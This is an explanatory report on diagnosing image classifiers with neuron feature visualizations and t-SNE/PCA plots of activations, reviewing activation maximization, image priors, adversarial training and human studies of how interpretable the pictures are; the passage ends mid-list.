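# Neuron visualizations and plots of data as ways of diagnosing image classifiers

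## What the two kinds of picture show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples. A network can have millions of weights, and few of them mean anything on their own. So people who want to know what a network has learned and where it is likely to fail often turn its internal numbers into pictures, which are of two kinds. One kind shows what a single part of the network responds to. The other shows a large set of images as dots, with two dots close together when the network processes those images in similar ways.

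### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The network's working parts are units, or neurons, in successive layers. In the plainest kind of layer a unit takes every number from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products to a constant, the bias:

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The unit then passes z through a fixed function, commonly max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image, and the next layer takes it as input.

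Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, where each unit covers a small window of the image and the network applies the same weights at every position. Each set of weights produces a map of activations, called a channel, with one number per position. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) compares this to template matching, since the weighted sum is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern of weights. The first layer of AlexNet, an early classifier, has 96 such templates of 11 by 11 pixels, mostly edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours. The next layer combines edges into corners and curves, and later layers build more complete shapes. In still deeper layers, some channels seem to match things we have names for. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which studies the classifier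 GoogLeNet, describes several channels that respond to floppy ears, each most strongly to a slightly different droopiness or length.

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network on colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. The network has four convolutional layers with 32, 32, 64 and 64 channels, and two pooling steps that shrink the maps by keeping only the highest value in each 2-by-2 block. Two fully connected layers follow, with 4,096 and 512 units, and then ten outputs, one per class. The 512-unit layer is called the penultimate layer because it is the last before the class scores. The raw score for a class is its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training starts from random weights and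 repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the correct class.

### The table of activations

Running a few thousand images through a trained network and recording the activations of one layer produces a table with one row per image and one column per unit. Each row is the layer's representation of that image. Rauber and colleagues did this for 2,000 test images, so their table for the 512-unit layer has 2,000 rows and 512 columns.

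In a convolutional layer, each channel produces a whole map for each image, so an investigator has to decide how to fit the layer's output into a row. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures this output as a cube, with two axes for position and one for the channel. The investigator can either lay all the cube's cells end to end or reduce each map to one number, such as its maximum. Birchfield's lecture notes, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), use one number per map, which gives 16 numbers per image. This is convenient, but it discards where in the image each channel responded.

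An invented table with four photographs and three units is enough to show how the two views differ.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat on grass | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Car on a road | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Car on grass | 0 | 6 | 4 |

In the feature-space view, an investigator picks a column. Unit C has its highest activations on the two photographs with grass in them (its top-activating images), so a fair first guess is that C responds to grass. The guess is less certain with real photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where the picture alone does not show whether the bird or the branch matters. The paper also points out that the most informative image for a unit may not be in the collection. One way around this is to have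 a computer construct a new image, step by step, that drives the unit's activation as high as it will go. This synthetic image is called a feature visualization, and it adds a row to the table.

In the data-space view, the investigator compares rows, treating each as a point in a space with one axis per unit and measuring the straight-line distances between them. The two cats are 4 apart and so are the two cars, while the cat on the sofa and the car on the road are √(5² + 6²), or about 7.8, apart. The four points form a rectangle whose long side separates cats from cars and whose short side separates grass from no grass. These four points fit on a flat page without loss, but methods such as t-SNE and PCA have to reduce two thousand points in 512 dimensions to two or three dimensions, with some distortion.

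The two readings are sensitive to different things. *Visualizing Representations* (2015), a blog post on inspecting networks through plots of their layers, notes that swapping two neurons, or rotating the whole representation, leaves every distance between images unchanged. Replacing columns A and C of the invented table with (A + C)/√2 and (A − C)/√2 leaves the rectangle exactly the same but removes the column for grass. Down the four rows, the first new column is 3.5, 6.4, 0 and 2.8, and the second is 3.5, 0.7, 0 and −2.8. Neither picks out the grass photographs. So a data plot cannot show which unit carries the information about grass, or whether any single unit does, and inspecting columns one at a time can miss a pattern that the layer spreads over several. The feature-space view therefore includes chosen directions in a layer, meaning weighted combinations of columns, as well as single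 units.

### Clashing names

This report uses "feature-space view" only for pictures of the features themselves, the columns. Birchfield uses "feature space" in another sense, in a section on t-SNE plots titled "Feature-space visualization". That title is reasonable because, if the units are features, the space with one axis per unit is a feature space, and the plot is a flattened view of it. But each dot in the plot represents an image, so this report calls the plot a data-space view.

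Other terms also vary between papers. Nguyen and colleagues use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, and treat "activation maximization" as another name for feature visualization. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* distinguishes a neuron, which is one channel at one position, from the channel as a whole. In this report, "unit" can mean either.

In other plots, each dot is a unit. Rauber and colleagues treated relationships between the representations of images and relationships between neurons as separate tasks. For the neuron plots, they defined the dissimilarity of two units as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between their columns. In the invented table, units A and B are never active on the same photograph and their correlation is −1. Because the formula uses the absolute value, their dissimilarity is 0 and they land on the same spot. Unit C is uncorrelated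 with both and lands at distance 1 from them. Anyone who mistook this for a plot of images would badly misread it, since two dots can coincide because their units respond to opposite things. Such a plot groups units by when they are active, and finding out what any of them responds to takes further work.

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels in one image to which a class score is most sensitive. It concerns a single decision, so it is neither a neuron visualization nor a plot of data.

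### Where the two views came from

Neither view began with image classifiers. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) presented a general method for placing each item in a dataset on a two- or three-dimensional map. Their opening examples of data with many variables include measurements of cell nuclei and word counts of documents, and the method doesn't require a neural network. Researchers soon applied it to hidden-layer activations. In 2015, *Visualizing Representations* called such plots fairly common. A year later, though, Rauber and colleagues found that most people used them as illustrations, offering loose evidence that a model worked, rather than to find out what was wrong with it.

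Feature visualization goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced activation maximization. The networks were deep belief networks and stacked denoising auto-encoders, which learn from images without labels, and the images were handwritten digits and small patches of natural scenes. Erhan and colleagues thought that researchers had plenty of quantitative comparisons between models but too few ways of looking at what a model had learned beyond its first layer. Le and colleagues had by then used the method to picture whole classes, again in a network trained without labels, according to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which took up the problem for convolutional classifiers.

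The two lines of work then stayed largely separate. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pointed out in 2018 that researchers had studied feature visualization and dimensionality reduction in isolation. This matters when choosing between them, because researchers who found one view useful had usually not tried the other on the same network.

### What there is to diagnose

The standard check on a classifier is its accuracy on a test set, the share of correct labels on images not used in training. Developers also compare accuracy on the training images with accuracy on a held-out set. A large gap suggests overfitting, where the network has fitted peculiarities of its training images, and low accuracy on both suggests underfitting. These checks take little computation, and if future images come from the same source as the test images, test accuracy directly estimates how often the network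 will be right.

An example in Birchfield's notes shows how test accuracy can mislead. A small network learned to tell cats from automobiles from 300 images of each, and reached 86.5% on clean test images. A second network trained on the same photographs, but with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner of every automobile image. On marked test images, the second network scored 98.0% and the first 83.5%. On clean test images, the second fell to 63.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The square is a spurious cue, meaning that it goes with the class in the training images but does not define it. Someone who had only the marked test set would have preferred the second network, even though it was much worse on clean images.

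The example is small, its figures come without repeat runs, and according to the preface, an AI model wrote most of the notes. The point would still hold with different numbers. Birchfield found the cue with heat maps, which peaked on the marked corner in nearly all the marked images. The notes include a t-SNE plot of the ordinary network, but they leave the same plot for the second network as an exercise and do not try feature visualization. The example therefore shows a limit to what accuracy can establish, but does not test whether either kind of picture would overcome it.

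Diagnosis here covers three tasks. One is to judge whether what the network learned from its training images will generalise to new ones, possibly from a different source. Accuracy on the marked images could not show whether the network had learned about cars or about corner squares.

Another use is to find faults that the available images display, where the difficulty is noticing the errors or the pattern behind them. Overall accuracy can hide such a pattern. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of 10,000 test images right, and 200 of those images show animals at night, of which it gets half wrong. Those 200 images account for 100 of the 500 errors. The error rate on the other images is about 4%, and if the night images were no harder than the rest, overall accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point. A coherent group like this is a blind spot. Breaking accuracy down by class will not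 reveal it unless the group happens to line up with a class.

Birchfield's two test sets show that the cause of such a fault and the errors it produces can appear in different images. The cause is present only in the marked images, and almost all the errors are in the clean ones.

The remaining task is to find faults that do not appear in the available images. The clearest case is a trojan, where someone has tampered with a network so that a particular trigger, such as a small sticker, makes it produce a wrong label of their choosing. The network can be as accurate as any other on images without the sticker, so testing it on ordinary photographs does not reveal the fault. A data plot of those photographs does not reveal it either, because no dot represents an image with the sticker. Feature visualization does not require a photograph of the sticker, so in principle it could reveal the trigger,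 provided that some unit or direction responds to it and the synthetic image is clear enough to recognise.

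## Making a picture of what a neuron responds to

Whether people can recognise a trigger, or anything else, in a synthetic image depends a good deal on how the investigator makes it. The basic procedure is short, but on an ordinary classifier it mostly produces noise. Much of the research since 2009 has therefore gone into adding constraints, and each constraint changes what the picture is evidence for.

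### Climbing the gradient

The investigator first chooses a number inside the network to raise. It can be the activation of one unit at one position, the average over a whole channel, a weighted combination of units, or the logit of a class. The image starts as random noise, and the network's weights stay fixed. The program computes the gradient, which has one entry per pixel value and gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. It then moves the whole image a small step in that direction, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times:

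x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the chosen activation and η is the step size. Training uses similar arithmetic, but adjusts the weights and keeps the images fixed.

If pixel values can grow without limit, an activation often can too, so the search needs a constraint. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average length of the images in their dataset. An image's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. For a first-layer unit, which only adds up weighted pixels, the image of a given length that activates it most is a scaled copy of the unit's weights.

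For example, a unit with two inputs and weights (3, 4) has activation a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Suppose inputs may have length at most 1. The climb starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so a step with η = 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4), and shrinking that back to length 1 gives (0.96, 0.29), with activation 4.04. The next two steps reach 4.56 and 4.80. The climb levels off at (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way as the weights, with activation 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. No allowed input has a higher activation, because the activation equals the length of the weight vector (5) times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them.

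Now suppose that the second input is zero in every real image, so that all real inputs lie along (1, 0). The best real input reaches only 3. The synthetic optimum never occurs in the data, and most of its activation comes from the second input. It is therefore a misleading description of what the unit does on the data, but it correctly describes what the unit would do with a new kind of input, which we could not have learned by looking at real inputs.

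Units in deeper layers are not linear, so the climb can stop at a local peak. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues report the same tendency in their 2019 survey but consider it a drawback, since a unit can respond to several kinds of image. For example, one face unit in CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, responds to both human and lion faces.

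In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made several pictures for a unit at once, adding a term to the optimization objective that rewards differences between them. For one GoogLeNet unit, a single picture suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. The images that activated the unit most were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with fur-like colour and texture. The added term can also introduce irrelevant details, including stray eyes. Other researchers vary the starting point, for example by using averages of clusters of real images.

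To make a picture of a class, the investigator has to choose whether to maximize its logit or its probability. Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures from logits. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is to lower the scores of rival classes, though they thought the softmax function might instead make the optimization harder. But according to the survey, a picture made from the logit for "hartebeest" also raises the score for "impala", a similar antelope, sometimes above the score for "hartebeest". In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) measured how often networks recognize the intended class in pictures made from them. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, assigned the intended class to only 21% of the pictures from one standard method and 29% from another.

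### Restraining the image

If the only restraint is a limit on pixel values, gradient ascent usually produces something like coloured static. The survey shows one such image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper. Olah and colleagues found that carefully tuning the step size does not remove the static, although traces of what the unit detects tend to appear if the ascent runs long enough. They suspect that the static comes partly from layers that pool or skip positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. It also seems closely related to adversarial examples, images that a network mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice.

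The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty from the activation:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is large for images that do not look natural, and λ sets its weight. Some restraints are terms of this kind. Others serve much the same purpose by altering the image between steps or limiting which images the search can reach.

The simplest choices of R concern pixel values. A penalty on their squares discourages extreme colours. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 5 and a row with 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 scores 1. This penalizes speckle more than a single clean edge. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. These methods make the picture smoother, but Olah and colleagues point out that they weaken real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths within regions but not across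 strong edges, helps a little.

Another way to reduce static is to move, turn and rescale the image by small random amounts before each step. A pattern then scores well only if the unit responds to it in many slightly different positions. Static mostly disappears because it depends on the exact alignment of pixels. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

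They combined this with Fourier parameterisation. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the large shapes to fine ones that carry detail, and the program can adjust the waves instead of the pixels. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the broad waves, and scaling the waves to match makes large shapes form quickly and fine noise slowly. In principle this changes only the path of the search, not which image scores highest, but it reduced the noise even with every other restraint switched off. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different final image. A later version, magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), fixes the strength of every wave at a value typical of natural images and adjusts only the phase, which is where the wave's peaks fall.

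*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) got clearer pictures by combining several hand-designed constraints. According to the survey, such constraints improve only local appearance. For example, a picture for "bell pepper" may contain shiny green fragments all over the frame but no whole pepper.

A learned image generator produces whole objects. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, used a second network, G, which turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search changes the code y and leaves the pixels to G:

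y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The pictures look almost like photographs when λ = 0.005 and each number in the code is kept within a range typical of real images. Generators trained to rebuild images from the codes of convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those trained on the codes of fully connected layers produced coherent objects, perhaps because fully connected layers combine information from the whole image.

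### What the network contributed and what the prior contributed

An assumption about what images normally look like is called a prior, and all these restraints are priors of different strengths. A prior can make the picture misleading, as the unit with weights (3, 4) shows. Let R(x) = x₂², so that the penalty grows as the input moves away from the real data. With λ = 10, the optimum is about (0.98, 0.17), and the unit appears to respond almost entirely to the first input. With λ = 1.46, the optimum is (0.8, 0.6), which is also the unpenalised optimum for a different unit with weights (4, 3). A viewer who sees only (0.8, 0.6) cannot tell which unit produced it.

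Olah and colleagues arrange the methods on a scale from weak to strong restraints. Weak restraints avoid misleading correlations but give images unlike anything in normal use, while strong restraints give more realistic images but can introduce misleading correlations. This matters for finding spurious cues, as an example in the 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues shows. If a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the grass may be irrelevant, but if an image synthesised for "lawn mower" contains grass, they argue, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to it. This argument is fair if the generator can draw a mower on bare concrete just as easily, but a generator trained on photographs in which mowers nearly always stand on grass might add grass whether or not the unit responds to it.

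They did test how much the generator itself shapes the pictures. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the images into quarters and shuffled them for the first network, recoloured them for the second and blurred them for the third. The same generator then produced normal-looking pictures for the ordinary classes and shuffled, recoloured or blurred pictures for the altered ones, so it does not make everything look natural. But these changes were large, and the networks had the same architecture as the one used to train the generator. The experiment did not test anything as subtle as a patch of grass behind a mower. They also found that the generator draws faces badly, and they chose its settings by picking the best-looking results.

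Some pictures lacked a clear whole object, such as one with a school bus half out of the frame. Only 2% of the training images for "school bus" showed the whole bus in a standard view. In a further experiment, the team moved the standard, complete views from five categories into new classes and retrained the network. The pictures for the new classes showed complete objects. In these cases, the original pictures lacked clear whole objects because of what the network had learned, which the method had shown accurately.

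### Using real images instead

At the strong end of Olah and colleagues' scale, the search covers only existing images. The investigator runs the whole dataset through the network, sorts the images by the unit's activation and looks at the top few, commonly nine. For a channel, Görgün and colleagues cut training images into patches, score each patch by the channel's average activation and keep the highest-scoring ones. Using patches narrows down which part of the scene matters, and keeping at most one per image prevents a single photograph from filling the set.

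These pictures are real images, and the investigator can look further down the ranking to see what activates the unit moderately. However, the choice of nine is arbitrary, and according to the survey, the top nine may show only one of several things that the unit responds to. The more basic weakness is that when things always occur together in real images, the investigator cannot tell which of them the unit responds to.

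Suppose that the first input measures how much bird is in the image and the second how much branch, and that every real image has equal amounts of both, (t, t). Units with weights (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) then all have activation 4t, so their top-activating images are the same, even though one responds only to birds and another only to branches. Unrestrained optimisation distinguishes them, with optima at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). This is what Olah and colleagues mean by saying that optimisation separates causes from correlates. A prior strong enough to force equal amounts of bird and branch would remove this advantage. Cutting images into patches helps if the bird and the branch fall in different patches, but not if the two features are, say, the colour and the texture of the same feathers.

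### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The 2009 procedure is still used almost unchanged. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same objective and update rule. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, use it on convolutional classifiers and mention the familiar problem that the images are often hard to make out and look quite different from real ones.

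The target has changed more. Two recent papers visualise features from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-describes a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. *SALVE* (2025) combines penalties on the size of pixel values and total variation with random transformations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) works in Fourier space for 2,048 steps, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and scaling of up to 10%, both wider than the 2017 ranges. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to raise the summed activation of a group of units that contributed to a prediction. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the idea beyond classifiers to features inside diffusion models, which generate images.

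*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises a text prompt to produce images that activate a chosen unit. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the gradient of the unit's activation flows back through both to change the choice of words. The viewer gets a realistic picture and a readable phrase. The prior is extremely strong, because the search can find only images that Stable Diffusion draws from a short prompt, and it would probably miss a trigger that has no everyday name. Carnemolla and colleagues think that activation maximisation has made limited progress in recent years, partly because its pictures are so hard to interpret.

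*VITAL* matches the activations of real images instead of maximising an activation. Its reference images are random photographs of the class for a logit, and top-activating patches for an inner unit. It records how each channel's activations are distributed over those images, then adjusts the synthetic image until its own sorted activations match. Maximisation tends to fill a picture with copies of one feature, such as an eye, because each copy raises the activation. Under *VITAL*, the copies worsen the match because they give a channel too many high values. For inner units, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by its relevance to the target, which is meant to keep out features such as grass that merely appears with an animal.

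*VITAL* checked its results by placing synthetic pictures of five dog breeds in a t-SNE plot with real photographs. The pictures from plain Fourier optimisation formed one cluster away from all the real dogs, while the *VITAL* pictures fell within the correct clusters. The plot was a check on the visualizations, and neither was used to look for a fault in the classifier. Because the method depends on reference images, it can also miss part of what a neuron responds to. If every reference input lies along (1, 0), matching them should give a picture along (1, 0), which would not show the unit's larger weight on the second input.

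### Comparing one network with another

All these restraints act on the picture. It is also possible to leave the picture alone and change how the network is trained. In adversarial training, the weights have to give a low error on every training image even after the worst small change to it:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the change to the image x, y for the correct label and L for the error. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ResNet-50 networks trained with this adversarial training and with standard training, on ImageNet and on a simpler version with nine broad groups such as dogs and fish. They then altered images to increase the activation of single units in the penultimate layer, using no penalties or transformations. The standard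 network gave largely meaningless images, which often still resembled the starting image, while the adversarially trained network gave recognisable ones. In the adversarially trained network, a unit produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images, and the pattern also appeared in the test images that activated the unit most.

The two-input unit suggests why. On real inputs along (1, 0), weights of (3, 4) and (3, 0) give identical activations. Ordinary training doesn't correct the 4, because the input it multiplies is always zero. But a small change of length ε can shift the first unit's activation by 5ε and the second's by only 3ε, so adversarial training favours the second. The optimum for (3, 0) is (1, 0), which is a real input, so the picture looks like the data without any prior on the image.

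Engstrom and colleagues' result also changes how one might think about the static. Olah and colleagues describe it as a kind of cheating that should be removed so that the viewer can see what the unit does in real life. Engstrom and colleagues hold that standard networks depend on patterns people cannot recognise, so a restraint that hides those patterns may hide part of what the network learned. Both views can be right, since the first concerns how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs and the second concerns everything it would respond to.

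A clearer picture therefore does not mean that a network is more accurate. The units with weights (3, 4) and (3, 0) behave identically on every real input, yet only one gives a realistic picture. Engstrom and colleagues note that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy a little, so the network with the better pictures may do slightly worse on the ordinary test set. Their experiment compared how the pictures looked and did not test whether a viewer could use them to choose the better classifier.

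Applying the same restraint to both networks does not make the comparison fair either. The 2016 generator was trained on CaffeNet's representations, and it produced worse pictures for GoogLeNet and still worse ones for ResNet, although ResNet is more accurate than CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues said that building a generator that works equally well across architectures was an open challenge. Among networks with the same architecture, however, they found that picture quality tended to rise with accuracy.

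*VITAL* shows how much the choice of method can matter. Görgün and colleagues made class pictures for five networks and used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to identify the class in each picture. The table gives the percentage that CLIP identified correctly.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | *VITAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 |
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 |
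| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 |

Pictures made with Fourier optimisation or MACO suggest that, of the five networks, ViT-L-32 has the most recognisable classes and ViT-L-16 the least. *VITAL* reverses this, placing ViT-L-16 highest and ViT-L-32 lowest. CLIP named 64.8% of real photographs correctly, and it did even better on the *VITAL* pictures for ViT-L-16. Five networks are a small sample, and CLIP is only a stand-in for a human viewer, but the ranking changes with the method, so it cannot be a property of the networks alone. Differences in content, such as grass appearing in one network's lawn mowers but not in another's, are a better basis for comparison, especially if they persist under more than one kind of restraint.

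## Testing whether a neuron picture can be believed

A neuron picture depends so much on how the investigator makes it that looking clear or realistic is no evidence that it describes the unit correctly. Researchers have tested whether these pictures are accurate in two ways. In one, people look at pictures of what a unit responds to and predict its response to other images. In the other, the investigator feeds the pictures back into the network and measures whether it processes them the way it processes photographs of the same thing.

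### Predicting a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can predict the activations of units in the middle of a network. They say nobody had done this before. Each trial concerned one channel of GoogLeNet. The participant saw reference images that activate the channel strongly on one side of the screen and reference images that activate it very weakly on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's range of activations and one from the bottom. The participant picked the one they thought activates the channel strongly, rated their confidence, and then learned the right answer.

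The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. The ten participants in the first experiment scored 82 ± 4% with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (± two standard errors). Without any reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. So people learned something about the units from the synthetic images, but they learned more from photographs. When participants were right, they were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them.

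The result held for most layers. It does not seem to depend on which units the experimenters picked, because units chosen for being easy to interpret gave only slightly better scores than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, there was no significant difference between laypeople and people who knew about convolutional networks. This experiment also varied how much the participants saw, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for the smallest and largest displays.

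| Reference images on screen | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 |

Synthetic images scored 82% with the full display in the first experiment and 72% in the second, so neither figure is a fixed property of the method. Photographs scored higher in both experiments, and their lead was larger with the full display (19 points) than with a single image (9 points).

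Photographs may have an unfair advantage here, because the images to be judged are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. That's reasonable, but the task doesn't test whether an explanation separates causes from correlates. If every bird in the dataset sits on a branch, nine photographs of birds on branches are enough to pick out a tenth, whether the unit responds to birds, to branches or to both. A synthetic image of a bird alone could not earn a higher score.

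The experiment was also designed to get people's best performance. The two query photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range, and choosing between two moderately activating images would presumably be harder. Borowski and colleagues tested only one visualization method, and they point out that their task cannot show whether the pictures help with other jobs, such as comparing networks. Participants did not look for faults in the classifier and had no data plot to compare with the neuron pictures.

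### Causes, and more capable networks

In *How well do feature visualizations support causal understanding of CNN activations?*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what in an image makes the activation high, as opposed to which images tend to have high activations. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) quotes their conclusion that there was no evidence that a widely used feature visualization method gives people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives. The argument for optimisation predicts that synthetic images have an advantage, and the people in the study did not show one, though this doesn't show that synthetic images are worse for the purpose. Geirhos, Zimmermann and Brendel co-wrote all three of these papers, so the results are less independent than the number of papers suggests.

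Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later extended the prediction task to other networks in *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models*, comparing nine networks using 80 units from each. According to Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to interpret. For example, participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them.

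### Solving the task by elimination

Colin and colleagues doubt that such scores measure understanding. In one of their example trials, it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common, but the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, which is enough to choose the right photograph. A participant can therefore answer correctly by knowing only what the unit does not respond to.

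To find out how much this matters, they reran the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, changing only the reference images. Instead of strongly activating images, participants saw images from the exact middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which reveal little or nothing about what the unit detects. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 51.3% to 55.9%).

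These baselines differ enough to reverse the comparison between the networks. ResNet-50's 83% is 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32's 80% is 26 or 27 points above its own, so ViT-B/32 now seems slightly easier to interpret instead of slightly harder. Subtracting a baseline is a rough correction, since someone who understands a unit doesn't also need elimination, but a three-point difference in raw scores clearly cannot settle which network is more interpretable.

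The control experiment casts less doubt on the finding that synthetic images are informative. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, participants could not answer by elimination, yet they still scored 64% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Elimination might explain part of the much larger gap between the two image types in the full display, if it is easier to see what a unit ignores from nine photographs than from nine synthetic images, but neither study tested this.

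Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. In one of them, the participant studies a feature and then clicks on the place in a new image where it should be active. The click is scored against a heat map of where the feature responds. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and m the same share for a pixel of average heat. A click above the average scores

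0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m)

and one below it scores 0.5 × p/m. If m is 0.7, a click on a pixel with p = 0.94 scores 0.9. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, but it is really the score for a pixel of average heat. Someone clicking at random would average 0.25 on the 70% of pixels below the average and 0.75 on the rest, or 0.40 overall. The more concentrated the heat map, the lower this figure, so the scale is a little hard on features that respond in one small area.

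They applied the task to six vision transformers, testing features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a late layer of each. Two were ordinary networks trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. The larger of the two ordinary networks scored 86 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the four foundation models, which are about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. Networks whose features respond in small areas of an image scored higher, despite the scale's slight bias against them.

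Scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy on ImageNet. The estimated rank correlation was −0.48, but with only six networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. It is safer to conclude that accuracy did not guarantee interpretability in this set than to conclude, as Colin and colleagues do, that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated.

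A viewer's feeling of having understood a picture is also weak evidence that they have. In a companion task, people described features in words and rated how sure they were. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network on which people scored lowest for clicking in the right place.

In both tasks, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps of those photographs, all at once. The study compares networks, so its results cannot show how much the synthetic image contributed.

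### Comparing how the network processes pictures and photographs

All of these experiments depend on human viewers, but Geirhos and colleagues devised a check that doesn't. They argue that if a picture is supposed to explain how a network processes photographs of cats, the network should process the picture in much the same way as it does those photographs.

They used units in the last layer of GoogLeNet because each stands for a known class, so nobody has to guess what it should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each with the method of Olah and colleagues, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. They then ran the photographs and visualizations through the network and recorded the activations at each of its 138 layers and sub-layers. At each layer, they compared the activations for pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation,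 which is 1 if both sets of activations put the units in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

At each layer, they averaged this similarity over three kinds of pair:

- two photographs from the same class, such as two cats, for the highest similarity that one could expect from a good picture (s)
- two photographs from different classes, such as a cat and an airplane, for the similarity of unrelated images (d)
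- a photograph and a visualization of the same class (v)

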